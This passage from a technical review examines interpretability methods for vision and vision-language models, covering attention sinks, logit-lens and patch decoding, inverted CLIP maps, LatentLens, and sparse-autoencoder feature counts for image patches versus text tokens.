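| Qwen3-VL-2B | 12% | 0.03 | 28% → 23% | 68% → 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 63% | 1.20 | 1% → 0% | 68% → 65% |

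In Qwen3-VL-8B, the edit changes the attention map greatly but hardly changes the answers. The sinks receive two-thirds of the in-image attention but contribute little because their value vectors are short. Most of the attention in the unedited map therefore falls on patches that have little effect on the answer.

The edit leaves attention to the target box about the same, and the box ranks first only because the sinks have dropped out of the ranking. Most of the freed attention goes to the text sink, whose share rises from 57 to 67 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the visual sinks had "borrowed" this attention, but softmax alone could produce much of the same shift. When a token drops out, the others grow in proportion to their existing shares, and the text sink's share was already the largest.

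Forty-seven per cent is much better than chance, since a random patch would land in the box less than once in 200 tries. But the choice of layer matters as much as the edit. Qwen3-VL-8B's unedited map finds the target in 80 per cent of images at its best layer, near the middle of the network.

Zhang and colleagues also used the maps to choose a region of the image, which they enlarged and showed to the model again while it was reasoning. With Qwen3-VL-8B on V*, the enlarged region contained the centre of a target in 22 per cent of cases with the raw map and 90 per cent with the cleaned one. Across seven models and four tests, showing the enlarged region raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points with raw maps and 4.1 with cleaned maps. The cleaned map is therefore useful for finding evidence, but these results don't show that the model had used that evidence in its first answer.

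The edit can also make a model less accurate. In Qwen3-VL-2B, it created a new sink in an early layer and lowered accuracy by seven percentage points. Limiting the edit to the upper three-quarters of the layers brought accuracy back to 65 per cent, compared with 66 per cent in a second run without the edit.

### Why Gemma 4 is different

Most layers of Gemma 4 use a sliding window, which lets each token attend only to a limited number of preceding tokens. When an image takes up 1,080 tokens, the question tokens in those layers cannot attend to the text before the image, including the text sink. A few image tokens then receive 63 to 81 per cent of the attention within the image.

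These sinks have value vectors of ordinary size. In the 12-billion-parameter model, their contribution is 1.20 times as long as the total output, which is possible because other contributions partly cancel it. Editing their keys didn't clean the map, and it considerably changed the probabilities for the first answer token. The KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes, was 0.53, compared with 0.004 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

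Zhang and colleagues propose that Gemma 4's image sinks substitute for the missing text sink. They tested this by limiting the image to about 260 tokens, so that the whole prompt fitted inside the window. Text before the image then received 37 to 49 per cent of the question's attention, up from none, and the image's share fell from over 50 per cent to between 14 and 19 per cent. This only partly fits the proposal, because the regained attention was spread over the text and little of it went to the text sink. The smaller limit also made the image coarser. Even if the sinks contribute a lot to the output, they may not contain any information about the picture, since a contribution that is the same for every picture could be just as large.

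### Where do visual sinks come from, and do they mean anything?

Zhang and colleagues attribute visual sinks mainly to the language model. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder, but the first uses the Qwen2.5 language model and the second uses Qwen3. Sinks receive 2 per cent of in-image attention in the first and 24 per cent in the second. This suggests that the language model matters, but the two models were also trained differently and ran with different system prompts. However, two small models that use Qwen3 fall below the 15 per cent threshold that Zhang and colleagues set for counting a model as having sinks.

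Other researchers trace some sinks to the vision encoder. *When Sinks Help or Hurt* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates these from sinks that arise in the language model, and *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Luo, Fan and colleagues follow the encoder's high-norm tokens, usually three to five per image, into the language model, where they have very large values in three components that differ from the two Kang and colleagues used.

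Luo and colleagues regard the encoder's sinks as summaries of the picture. They tested the language model on 600 questions about images, giving it either only the sink tokens or only the other image tokens. The model did well with only the sinks on questions about the overall content of simple images, and did better without them on questions about local detail. Decoding the sinks into words also tended to produce the name of the main object.

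Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, reached the opposite conclusion about the same model. They consider the encoder's high-norm tokens placeholders with no meaningful information about the image. They averaged these tokens within each of 1,000 images, and the averages had a cosine similarity above 0.99 between images. Removing the tokens changed the model's average score on a range of tests from 52.7 to 52.8.

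The similarity figure is weak evidence for this, because a few huge components can dominate it, as in the registers that Lappe and Giese studied. The removal test is stronger, but it shows only that the model does not need these tokens. The tokens could still summarise the image if other tokens contain the same information, and both experiments would then give the same results.

The two studies also conflict on how much attention the language model gives the encoder's sinks. Redundancy cannot explain this conflict, and neither study resolves it. Luo and colleagues measured an average attention weight of 1.13 per cent on each of the encoder's sinks, compared with 1.27 per cent on each of the language model's own sinks and 0.15 per cent on each other visual token. Fan and colleagues report that the language model largely disregards the encoder's sinks.

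Part of the wider disagreement is about which tokens count as sinks. The sinks in Luo and colleagues' study receive about seven or eight times as much attention as an ordinary visual token, far below Zhang and colleagues' threshold of 100 times the uniform level, so a result about one group need not hold for the other.

Fan and colleagues' analysis also suggests that the encoder and the language model both help create sinks. The visual tokens that later become sinks in the language model already have a similarity above 0.95 across images when they enter its first layer. The second layer's MLP then turns them towards the start marker's direction. This would mean that the visual input determines which tokens are candidates and the language model makes them into sinks.

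### Does moving the attention help?

If sinks waste attention, moving that attention to relevant patches might improve the answers. Kang and colleagues spread the sinks' attention over other visual tokens in selected heads and reported better results on many tests. In *RAR*, Kan (2026) reports gains on 20 benchmarks from another method for countering visual sinks. But when Zhang and colleagues tried two versions of redistribution, attention to the target rose up to 2.6-fold in Qwen3-VL-8B while accuracy stayed flat. They tested only two models this way, on V*, so differences in models or tasks may explain the conflicting results.

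Song and Yoo also report gains, but their method uses outside information. A separate vision model selects a region, and the method adds 5 to the attention scores inside it and subtracts 2 from those outside. This multiplies the attention weight of a patch inside the region, relative to one outside, by e⁷, or about 1,100. Any improvement could come from this hint about where to look, so it is weak evidence that the sinks do harm. Song and Yoo's main results also use the best layer for each benchmark, and they describe these figures as an upper bound.

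### Many visual tokens are dispensable

The language model can do without many visual tokens besides the sinks. Fan and colleagues sorted the visual tokens that enter the language model into three groups. Sinks attract attention but look almost the same in every image. "Dead" tokens also vary little between images but attract hardly any attention. Only the "alive" tokens, about 60 per cent of the total, carry information specific to the image. Removing the other 40 per cent did not reduce performance.

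One alive token can hold several kinds of information at once. When Fan and colleagues fitted an object or a piece of writing into a single patch, that patch's token could convey the object's identity, colour and shape, or the text itself. Much of this information was present before the token entered the language model. On most standard tests, skipping the language model's processing of the visual tokens, both the attention among them and the MLPs, had a negligible effect on the results.

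Zhang and colleagues found redundancy among the image tokens in the later layers of Qwen3-VL-8B. From layer 20 of 36 onwards, they kept only the half or the quarter of image tokens that received the most attention. No answers on V* changed, whether they ranked the tokens by the raw attention map or the cleaned one. By that depth, the information needed from the image may already have moved to the question's tokens. If so, a map from a late layer shows where attention goes after that move.

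### When the image attends to the text

Image generators work in the other direction, from text to image. In a diffusion transformer, which turns random noise into a picture over many steps, image tokens and text tokens attend to one another in a single sequence. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, studied Qwen-Image, which gets its text tokens from a vision-language model. That model is built to take chats as input, so the software wraps the prompt in a chat template. Five template tokens after the prompt mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply.

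On short prompts, these five tokens receive most of the attention that the image gives to the text. The next table adds the share they would receive if every text token got the same amount:

| Prompts | Prompt tokens, on average | Even share for the template | Actual share | Template token compared with prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "An apple" | 2 | 71% | 92% | 4.6 times |
| GenEval (short) | 7.9 | 39% | 76% | 6.4 times |
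| Qwen-Image-Bench (Chinese) | 60.5 | 8% | 36% | 6.2 times |
| DPG-Bench (long) | 82.1 | 6% | 29% | 7.2 times |

With long prompts, the prompt's words together receive more attention than the template, although each template token still gets about seven times as much as each prompt token. The image therefore attends mostly to the template only when the prompt is short.

At first, the template tokens contain little about the particular prompt. Li, Li and colleagues replaced them with an average over 100 other prompts, and the generated picture usually stayed almost the same, with a median similarity of 0.99. During generation, the first layer moves the prompt's meaning into the image tokens. In the second layer, the template tokens pick up the object's identity from the image tokens, which read it back in later layers. Interventions on the template tokens showed that they help preserve the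 object's identity. So a token can receive a great deal of attention, begin with almost no relevant content and still affect the result, unlike the visual sinks in Qwen3-VL.

The heads that attend most to the prompt's words seem to matter less. When Li, Li and colleagues removed the quarter of all heads that attend most to those words, the GenEval score fell by 1.4 points. But they removed them only in the late steps, when the picture's content is probably already fixed.

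In other image generators, sinks form in different places. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined two diffusion models with bidirectional attention, FLUX.1 and Z-Image, and one causal model, Infinity-2B. In the diffusion models, sinks formed among the text tokens, at the boundary between text and image, and in a corner of the image. The first token was the strongest sink in fewer than 1 per cent of these models' heads. In Infinity-2B, it was the strongest in 38 per cent of heads and among the top five in every head.

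This matches the expected effect of a causal mask. But Infinity-2B draws from coarse to fine, and its first token represents the whole canvas, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the mask from the effect of that token's role. Li, Yang and colleagues also found that disrupting some of the sink positions in the diffusion models had only a limited effect on the quality scores.

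## What do patches say when they are decoded into words or classes?

An attention map shows which tokens a model draws on, but not what those tokens contain. To find out, researchers can pass a token's hidden state through the layer that normally produces the model's output and see which word or class comes out. Doing this for every patch gives a map of how strongly each part of the picture decodes to "dog", for example. In some models the patches showing the dog score highest, while in others the background patches do.

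### The logit lens in text

A language model turns its final hidden state into a prediction with a matrix *U* that has one row per vocabulary entry. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the hidden state *h* after an earlier layer:

*p*(*v*) = entry *v* of softmax(*U* · Norm(*h*))

The method needs no training and gives a probability for every vocabulary entry. It can work because each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so hidden states from different layers have much in common.

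The method suits text because training makes the final hidden state at every position decode into the vocabulary. Training doesn't ensure this for earlier layers. Lincroft and colleagues note that these layers often decode to seemingly unrelated words, and that later layers converge on the final answer. A word that ranks first at layer 10 may drop out of the top ranks by the final layer, and the model may rely on information that never appears as the top-ranked word. The tuned lens, a later variant, trains a small correction for each layer.

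Even when the logit lens works well, it decodes the model's prediction of the next token rather than a description of the current one. At the word "couch", it may return "potato", because "couch potato" is a common phrase.

### Applying the class token's head to patches

In most ViT classifiers, the counterpart to *U* is a classification head that has one row per class and takes only the class token as input. Patch decoding applies this head to each patch token as if it were the class token. CLIP has no fixed classes, so researchers pass each patch token through CLIP's final projection and compare the result with the text embedding of a phrase such as "a photo of a dog".

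Training does not require patches to decode into anything, but early trials of the method produced maps that looked like a rough segmentation. In a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the patches on the cat decoded to a cat and those on the toilet to a toilet. Some patches decoded badly, partly because the head can only choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For example, the centre of a green apple decoded to a bagel.

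Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested how widely such maps can be trusted. They used photographs with object masks and assigned a patch to the object if more than half of its pixels lay inside the mask. For each photograph, they averaged the score for the correct class over the object patches and over the background patches. Their measure for a whole model is

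*A* = share of images in which the object's average score exceeds the background's

Random scores would give an *A* of about 50 per cent. Schaffer and colleagues call a model aligned if *A* is at least two-thirds, inverted if it is below one-third, and unexplainable in between. For most models, they decoded the patch tokens from before the last layer, because the head uses only the class token and so the loss does not affect the patch tokens that the last layer outputs. DINOv2's head also uses the average of the final patch tokens, so for that model they decoded the last layer's output.

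| Model | *A* | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% | 91.2% |
| ViT-S/16 | 98.4% | 88.3% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% | 95.6% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5% | 92.6% |
| DINOv2-L/14 with registers | 41.1% | 93.2% |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware training | 6.4% | 92.4% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% | 90.6% |
| SigLIP-B/32 | 22.5% | – |
| CLIP-L/14 | 4.3% | – |
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.0% | – |

Sharpness-aware training is meant to find weights at which small changes hardly affect the loss. Of the 25 classifiers, 19 were aligned, four were inverted and two fell in between. All 41 contrastive models were inverted.

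ViT-S/16 and DeiT-S/16 both cut a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches and classify the test photographs with about 90 per cent accuracy. But the object scores higher than the background in 98.4 per cent of images with ViT-S/16 and in only 1.4 per cent with DeiT-S/16. Since both models cut up the image in the same way, this difference probably comes from their training.

An inverted map can also help locate the object. With an *A* of 2 per cent, the background outscores the object in almost every image, so reversing the map's colours would usually highlight the object. An *A* of 50 per cent is the least informative, but even that can hide differences between classes. Before DINOv2-L's last layer, animals have inverted maps while the other classes show no clear tendency. After the last layer, animals show little tendency and the other classes are aligned.

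*A* does not measure the size of the difference, since an image counts as aligned even if the object scores only slightly higher. It also uses only the score for the correct class, so a dog patch in an aligned image may still score higher for "cat" than for "dog".

### What does not explain the inversion

Schaffer and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations, including vector length. The inverted classifiers often give negative scores, which a longer vector would make even lower. But when the researchers used cosine similarity, which ignores length, *A* hardly changed, going from 1.4 to 1.3 per cent for DeiT-S/16 and from 6.4 to 8.4 per cent for the ViT-B/16 with sharpness-aware training.

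Registers, which take over the role of high-norm patches, have no consistent effect either. *A* is higher with registers in the largest DINOv2 (96.8 per cent, against 75.6 without) but lower in the next largest (41.1 against 63.5).

For the contrastive models, the loss was a possible cause of the inversion. CLIP's loss compares each image with all the captions in a batch at once, whereas SigLIP's scores each image-caption pair separately. The team trained a SigLIP model with the architecture of an OpenCLIP model, and it was still inverted, though less strongly than the other contrastive models. More data and longer training did not remove the inversion either. In OpenCLIP-B/16, *A* was 13.8 per cent with the smallest dataset and shortest training, and 2.2 per cent with the largest dataset and longest training.

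Other researchers had already noticed CLIP's inverted maps and mostly treated them as a defect, which some corrected by changing the last attention block. Schaffer and colleagues reply that there was never a reason to expect aligned maps, because CLIP's training does not reward them.

### The same answers with opposite maps

They support this reply with a proof that a small transformer can solve a task perfectly with either kind of map. In the task, an image is a row of *N* numbers. One number comes from an object, which can be anywhere in the row, and the rest are background noise. For each class, a formula turns a number into evidence *e*, which is large if the class explains the number better than background noise does.

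Because the object's position is unknown, the best possible classifier adds up the evidence over all positions, *v* = *e*₁ + … + *e*(*N*). It then takes the logarithm and adds a constant for the class. A transformer with a single attention layer can do exactly this:

1. The embedding gives each patch its evidence for every class. The class token starts with zero evidence.
2. Every token attends equally to all tokens, and the value matrix multiplies the total by a number *α*. Attention therefore adds *αv* to every token.
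3. The class token now contains *αv*, and patch *n* contains *e*ₙ + *αv*.
4. The head divides by *α*, takes the logarithm and adds the constant.

For the class token, *α* cancels out and the head returns log *v* plus the constant. For a patch, the same head returns log(*e*ₙ/*α* + *v*) plus the constant, so its output depends on *α*.

Suppose the object patch has evidence 6 for the correct class and three background patches have evidence 1 each, so *v* = 9. Before the logarithm, which doesn't change the order, the head computes these values:

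| *α* | Class token | Object patch | Each background patch | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 15 | 10 | Aligned |
| −1 | 9 | 3 | 8 | Inverted |
| 100 | 9 | 9.06 | 9.01 | Almost flat |

All three versions give the same answer with the same confidence, so no loss computed from the model's output can favour one over another. In the inverted version, the object patch still contains evidence for the class. Attention reverses the sign of that evidence on its way to the class token, and the head reverses it back. Applying the head directly to the patch leaves out the first reversal, so the patch's evidence counts against the class.

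The proof covers every positive *α* (aligned), every *α* of −1 or below (inverted), and the limit as *α* becomes very large, whether positive or negative (flat). The first two results hold only on average, because a background number can resemble an object by chance.

Schaffer and colleagues acknowledge that their model is much simpler than a real ViT. Their model's head takes a logarithm, although they show that an ordinary linear head would choose the same classes and allow the same three kinds of map. Its vectors also need more components than there are classes, whereas ViT-B's vectors have 768 components for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The proof shows that a perfect classifier need not have an aligned map, but it doesn't establish which kind of map a real model will have.

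### The role of data and chance

To study what leads a model to one outcome or the other, the team trained hundreds of small ViTs on artificial images. Each image had 20 × 20 pixels of random noise with an 8 × 8 object at a random position, and the model cut it into a 10 × 10 grid of patches. The noise contained no information about the object's class, so any such information in a token from a patch with only background must have come from the object through attention.

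The strongest influence was how much the object's pixels varied compared with the background's:

| Variation | Classifiers | Contrastive models |
|---|---|---|
| Background much stronger | Mostly aligned | Mostly inverted |
| About equal | Mostly unexplainable | Mostly aligned |
| Object much stronger | Mostly inverted | Mostly inverted |

These were only tendencies. In one contrastive setup, three training runs that differed only in their random seed produced one aligned, one inverted and one unexplainable model. A result for one model may therefore not hold for another trained in the same way, so anyone who uses patch decoding has to check the particular model.

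The experiments do less to explain why CLIP is inverted. In photographs, the background often provides clues about the object, as water does about a boat, but the artificial images were designed to exclude such clues.

### LatentLens

Inside a vision-language model, visual tokens pass through a network that does have a vocabulary, although the training loss doesn't require them to decode into words. Krojer and colleagues compared three ways of putting visual tokens into words. One looks for the most similar rows of the input embedding table, and another is the logit lens. The third is their own method, LatentLens, which compares a visual token with words as they appear in context:

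1. They run about three million short image descriptions through the language model. At eight layers, they store the hidden states of the words, with at most 20 examples per vocabulary entry.
2. They run the vision-language model on an image and take the hidden state of one visual token at some layer.
3. They compute its cosine similarity with all the stored hidden states, including those from other layers.
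4. They return the words that belong to the most similar ones, along with the descriptions they came from.

For a patch on a clock tower, the closest match might be the word "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

The team tested 15 VLMs. They built nine themselves by combining three language models with three vision encoders and training only the connecting network on captions. The other six were released models. GPT-5 judged whether the five best words for a visual token fitted the image:

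| Method | What it compares the visual token with | Tokens judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | Words before the first layer | 32% |
| Logit lens | Rows of the output matrix | 24% |
| LatentLens | Words in context, at several layers | 68% |

These are averages over all models and layers. The logit lens stayed below 25 per cent in the early layers of every model. It did much better in late layers, reaching 60 to 80 per cent in the models built on the language model OLMo. The tuned lens did not improve on the logit lens.

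LatentLens gets better results partly because visual tokens seem to start out at a later stage of processing than words do. Even as they enter the language model, they resemble hidden states from its middle layers (often layer 8 or 16) more than they resemble input embeddings. This makes sense because they have already passed through a vision encoder.

On an image containing the written word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch" while the logit lens returned "potato". "Potato" is a reasonable prediction of the next word, but the judge may well reject it as a description of the patch.

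The average is 68 per cent, but results differ widely between models. LatentLens reached 86 per cent in Molmo-7B-D and between 55 and 62 per cent in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. In the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, it reached only 33 to 35 per cent. This contradicts the abstract's claim that most visual tokens are interpretable in all the models.

### What the judge accepts

GPT-5 saw the image with a red box around the visual token and its eight neighbours, together with the five words. A token counted as interpretable if at least one word met any of these conditions:

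- It named something visible in the box.
- It described a related idea, such as an activity or a mood.
- It named something elsewhere in the image.

Krojer and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5, by labelling 1,020 cases themselves. It agreed with their majority vote in 84.4 per cent of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68. GPT-5 is therefore a fairly good substitute for the researchers' own judgement, but the check didn't test whether people outside the team would accept the same words.

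This standard is lenient, because a patch of sky passes if one of its five words is "dog" and there is a dog anywhere in the picture. Five common words from image descriptions, such as "white" or "building", would also sometimes pass by chance, so the 68 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often random words pass.

LatentLens also has an advantage because it draws only on image descriptions and gives the judge whole words, while the logit lens draws on the full vocabulary, including punctuation, word fragments and unrelated words in other languages. Part of the gap between 68 and 24 per cent may come from this difference in vocabulary rather than from the hidden states. Limiting the logit lens to the words in the descriptions would show how large that part is.

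Another experiment shows that visual tokens decode into words partly because the model learned to write captions. For one pair of encoder and language model, 72.3 per cent of visual tokens were interpretable after training on captions. Training the connecting network on a spatial task instead lowered this to 38.1 per cent, and the closest matches no longer overlapped with those from caption training. It is unclear whether the remaining 38 per cent reflects real content or the generous standard.

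### How both results can be right

Schaffer and colleagues decoded patches by comparing one class's scores across positions, and found that the resulting map was often misleading. Krojer and colleagues decoded one position at a time, accepted any fitting word, and found one for most visual tokens. The two results are compatible because they come from different tests.

Even if every visual token passed Krojer and colleagues' test, a map for a particular word could still be inverted. Suppose a photograph shows a dog by the sea. The closest words for the water patches include "dog", and those for the dog patches include "fur" but not "dog". All these patches pass the test, because "dog" names something elsewhere in the image and "fur" names something in the box. But a map for "dog" would highlight the water instead of the dog.

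The readout differs too. CLIP's output projection gives inverted maps for CLIP-L/14, yet three of the VLMs that Krojer and colleagues built use a higher-resolution version of the same encoder, and their visual tokens are mostly interpretable. The connecting network between encoder and language model can explain this. It learns from captions how to translate patch tokens, and even a single linear layer can flip the sign of evidence that a patch encodes in reverse. In the pair that Krojer and colleagues tested, replacing the three-layer connecting network with a linear one changed the share of interpretable tokens by only 0.2 points. An inverted map is therefore not evidence that the patches lack information about the object, because CLIP's output projection may be the wrong tool for reading it.

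Neither study tests whether the model uses the decoded information. Krojer and colleagues name this as a limitation of their own work.

### Training visual tokens to be decodable

If visual tokens decode badly because no loss requires them to decode well, one can add such a loss. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, did this for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They used images in which a box marks the position of an object, such as a cat. With *p* for the probability that the logit lens gives to "cat" at a visual token after the last layer, the added loss is

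*L* = average of −log *p* over the tokens in the box + average of −log(1 − *p*) over the other tokens

The loss for a token inside the box is 4.6 if *p* is 0.01 and 0.7 if *p* is 0.5. For a token outside the box, a *p* of 0.01 gives a loss close to zero. Training minimises the usual next-token loss plus 0.5 × *L*.

The usual loss doesn't depend on the final-layer hidden states at image positions, because there is no later attention layer to carry their information to text positions. Similarly, the loss doesn't depend on the final patch tokens of a ViT whose head reads only the class token.

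The added loss made the maps much better at outlining objects. In the table, "map overlap" measures how well a thresholded map matches the object described in a phrase, on the RefCOCOg collection. POPE asks whether a given object is in the image, and VQAv2 is a general test with questions about images. All values are percentages:

| Test | Model | Original | Usual fine-tuning | With the added loss |
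|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map overlap | LLaVA-1.5 | 49.5 | 51.1 | 60.2 |
| Map overlap | Qwen2.5-VL | 53.2 | 54.5 | 65.9 |
| POPE | LLaVA-1.5 | 86.2 | 90.0 | 92.4 |
| POPE | Qwen2.5-VL | 86.8 | 90.5 | 93.9 |
| VQAv2 | LLaVA-1.5 | 78.8 | 78.9 | 79.0 |
| VQAv2 | Qwen2.5-VL | 80.5 | 80.6 | 80.9 |

For the POPE results in the table, the models were trained on questions of the same type. When Qwen2.5-VL was trained only on the RefCOCO collections, the added loss still raised its POPE accuracy, but only from 86.3 to 87.9 per cent. The added loss also made the models better at pointing to the centres of objects from categories absent from their training data. LLaVA-1.5's median error was 13.0 pixels with usual fine-tuning and 9.2 with the added loss.

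The models' answers improved along with the maps, but this doesn't show that decodable tokens caused the improvement. The added loss also trains the model on where each object is, which yes-or-no questions alone do not provide. Training the model on the same boxes in another way might have improved its answers just as much.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki describe the new maps as more faithful explanations, but their evidence is mainly that the maps agree with the marked objects. That makes the maps plausible, in the sense used for attention maps, without showing that they are faithful. The final hidden states at image positions cannot affect the answer, because text tokens in the last layer draw only on the hidden states that enter it. The better POPE scores suggest that training also changed earlier layers, but a map from the last layer cannot show which image information the answer relied on.

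Training also changes what we can learn from a sharp map. If a patch of fur decodes to "cat" in a model that was never trained to decode its patches, the map is evidence about how the model represents images. After training with the added loss, the same map mainly shows that the model has learned to reproduce its labels. Similarly, in text, the decoded final state is the model's prediction, and the logit lens reveals something new only at earlier layers.

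## Are sparse autoencoder features from patches comparable with those from text?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own list of features from the hidden states, whereas the logit lens depends on a fixed list of words or classes. The same method works for patches and subwords because the hidden states are vectors in both cases, but the results are hard to compare. The number of active features depends heavily on how researchers train the SAE, and a feature that is active at one patch may have been activated by information from another.

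### From hidden state to named feature

An SAE takes one hidden state *h*, computes an activation for every feature in its dictionary, and rebuilds the hidden state from the active ones:

*z* = ReLU(*Eh* + *a*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *b*

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so most entries of *z* are zero, and each column of *D* is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *a* and *b* to minimise

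‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* × (sum of the entries of *z*)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second penalises activity. A larger *λ* gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Top-K SAEs have no such penalty and keep only the *K* largest activations for each token. The BatchTopK variant keeps an average of *K* per token over a batch.

To name a feature, researchers look for the inputs on which it is most active. For a language model, they collect passages containing a token on which the feature is strong and describe what the passages have in common, often with the help of another language model. Neuronpedia, a public website, publishes such descriptions. For images, *D-Scope* (2026), a study of image generators, finds the token where the feature is strongest in each image and takes a crop centred on that token.

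Features are harder to name from image patches than from text passages. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* that a feature active on dogs could represent dogs in general, one breed or something the dogs are doing. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) add in *Beyond Semantics* that a "dog" feature may depend on the whole animal or only on the texture of its fur.

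### How many features does a patch need?

*Prisma*, by Joseph and colleagues, reports 500 or more active features per patch in CLIP-B/32, which uses 32-pixel patches, and 12 to 74 per token in the language model GPT-2 small. The GPT-2 range is cited to Bloom (2024), *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for All Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, but Bloom's table runs from 12 to 71.

Joseph and colleagues suggest that the gap shrinks if one allows for the number of tokens. CLIP-B/32 processes 49 patches and a class token, whereas GPT-2 can process 1,024 tokens at once:

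- One image has 50 × 500 = 25,000 active features.
- One full GPT-2 context has 1,024 × 12 to 1,024 × 74, or about 12,300 to 75,800.

Spread over 1,024 tokens, the image's 25,000 would come to about 24 per token, well within GPT-2's range.

This normalisation is hard to justify. An SAE encodes each hidden state separately, so the number of features it needs doesn't depend on the length of the sequence. No particular length of text corresponds to one photograph either, and 1,024 tokens is only the longest text GPT-2 accepts. Neuronpedia's *gpt2-small · 0-res-jb* lists a context size of 128 tokens for Bloom's SAEs. At that length, the text total falls to between 1,500 and 9,500, and the image's 25,000 would come to 195 per token, far above GPT-2's range.

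The total number of active features per image also varies widely. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained image SAEs with the same recipe and found 552 active features per token at layer 6 of DINOv2, but only 76 at layer 11, where the dictionary was half the size. DINOv2 uses 257 tokens per image, so the totals are about 142,000 and 19,500 active features.

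A fairer comparison holds reconstruction quality constant. The usual measure is explained variance, the share of the variation in the hidden states that the reconstruction reproduces. Ro and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs on several vision models with *K* set to 30, which allows a comparison at about 90 per cent:

| Model and layer | Trained by | Dictionary | Active per token | Variance explained |
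|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 10 | Bloom | 24,576 | 54 | 91.1% |
| CLIP-B/32, layer 2 | Joseph and colleagues | 49,152 | 718 | 90.6% |
| DINOv2-B, layer 6 | Li | 6,144 | 552 | 89.5% |
| SigLIP-B, layer 11 | Li | 6,144 | 223 | 90.4% |
| CLIP-B/16, last layer | Ro and colleagues | 24,576 | 30 | 90.1% |

The image SAEs have between 30 and 718 active features, a range that includes GPT-2's 54. It is therefore wrong, or at least premature, to claim that patches generally need ten times as many features as subwords. The table doesn't show that patches need fewer either, because the models and layers also differ. High-norm tokens may also make the image figures look better than they should, because these tokens account for much of the variation and Ro and colleagues' SAEs reconstruct them almost perfectly.

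### Four explanations for the gap

Joseph and colleagues offer four possible reasons for the high counts in CLIP. One is that researchers took their SAE training methods from language models, and these methods may not suit images well. The tables in *Prisma* support this explanation better than the text does. For the class token, Joseph and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs, which used between 314 and 935 active features depending on the layer, and top-K SAEs, which used 64. The top-K SAEs explained at least as much variance in most layers and at most one percentage point less in the others. In the last layer, they explained 84 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for a ReLU SAE with 386 active features.

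The SAEs for ordinary patches show the same pattern. In eleven of the twelve layers, the penalty *λ* was at most 0.0000003, and between about 760 and 1,010 features were active. In layer 10 it was 0.0001, over 300 times higher, and 89 features were active, but the reconstruction was poorer, explaining only 72 per cent of the variance. Joseph and colleagues also found that their top-K SAEs for patches still had features that respond to several unrelated things, even with 128 active at once, and took this as a sign that patches need more active features. An SAE that reconstructs activations well with few active features may still not have features that people can name.

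Patch size is another of the four explanations, since a larger patch shows more of the image. CLIP-B/16's patches have a quarter of the area of CLIP-B/32's. If the number of features grew in proportion to area, 500 for the larger patches would mean about 125 for the smaller ones, but Ro and colleagues needed only 30. Their layer and training method also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of patch size. A better test would be to train the same kind of SAE on two models that differ only in patch size.

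Sparsity varies with the type of token. In the SAEs that Joseph and colleagues trained on all of CLIP-B/32's tokens together, the class token had 10 active features at layer 2 and 1,189 at layer 11. This makes sense, since the class token contains nothing about the image at first. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) also reports that sparsity patterns differ by layer and token type. Varma and colleagues found slightly denser features when they trained SAEs only on registers or only on high-norm tokens.

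*Prisma* also cites an SAE for the image encoder of Kandinsky, an image generator, that has 122,631 active features on a single class token. The paper divides this number among the patches to get 479 per patch, then adjusts it to the length of a text to get 120. But the SAE encodes only the class token's vector, so dividing its features among other tokens doesn't make that encoding sparser.

The remaining explanation, and the hardest to test, is that images contain more information per token than text. Tokenisation should have the greatest effect close to the input. Bloom's SAE for layer 0 of GPT-2 reads the hidden state before any processing, when it is only a row of the embedding table plus a position vector, and twelve features explain 99 per cent of the variance. After CLIP-B/32's first layer, the patch SAE used 989 features to explain the same share. A gap here is plausible because patch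 vectors, unlike token embeddings, do not come from a short list. However, the patch SAE's sparsity penalty was close to zero, so the size of the gap is unknown.

The SAEs also differ in their training data. Bloom's were trained on 300 million tokens of web text, according to Hugging Face's *GPT2 Small SAEs*, while Joseph and colleagues' were trained on a single pass through ImageNet, about 64 million tokens.

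### Tracing a feature back to its cause

Naming a feature by its strongest patch fails if the cause lies elsewhere in the picture. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, developed a method to find the patches responsible. They trained SAEs on each layer of CLIP-L/14 and proceeded as follows:

1. They take an image and the token on which a feature is most active.
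2. They treat that one activation as the output to explain.
3. They trace it backwards with AttnLRP, the relevance propagation method, first through the SAE's encoder and then through the layers of the vision transformer.
4. This gives every patch of the image a score for its contribution to the activation.

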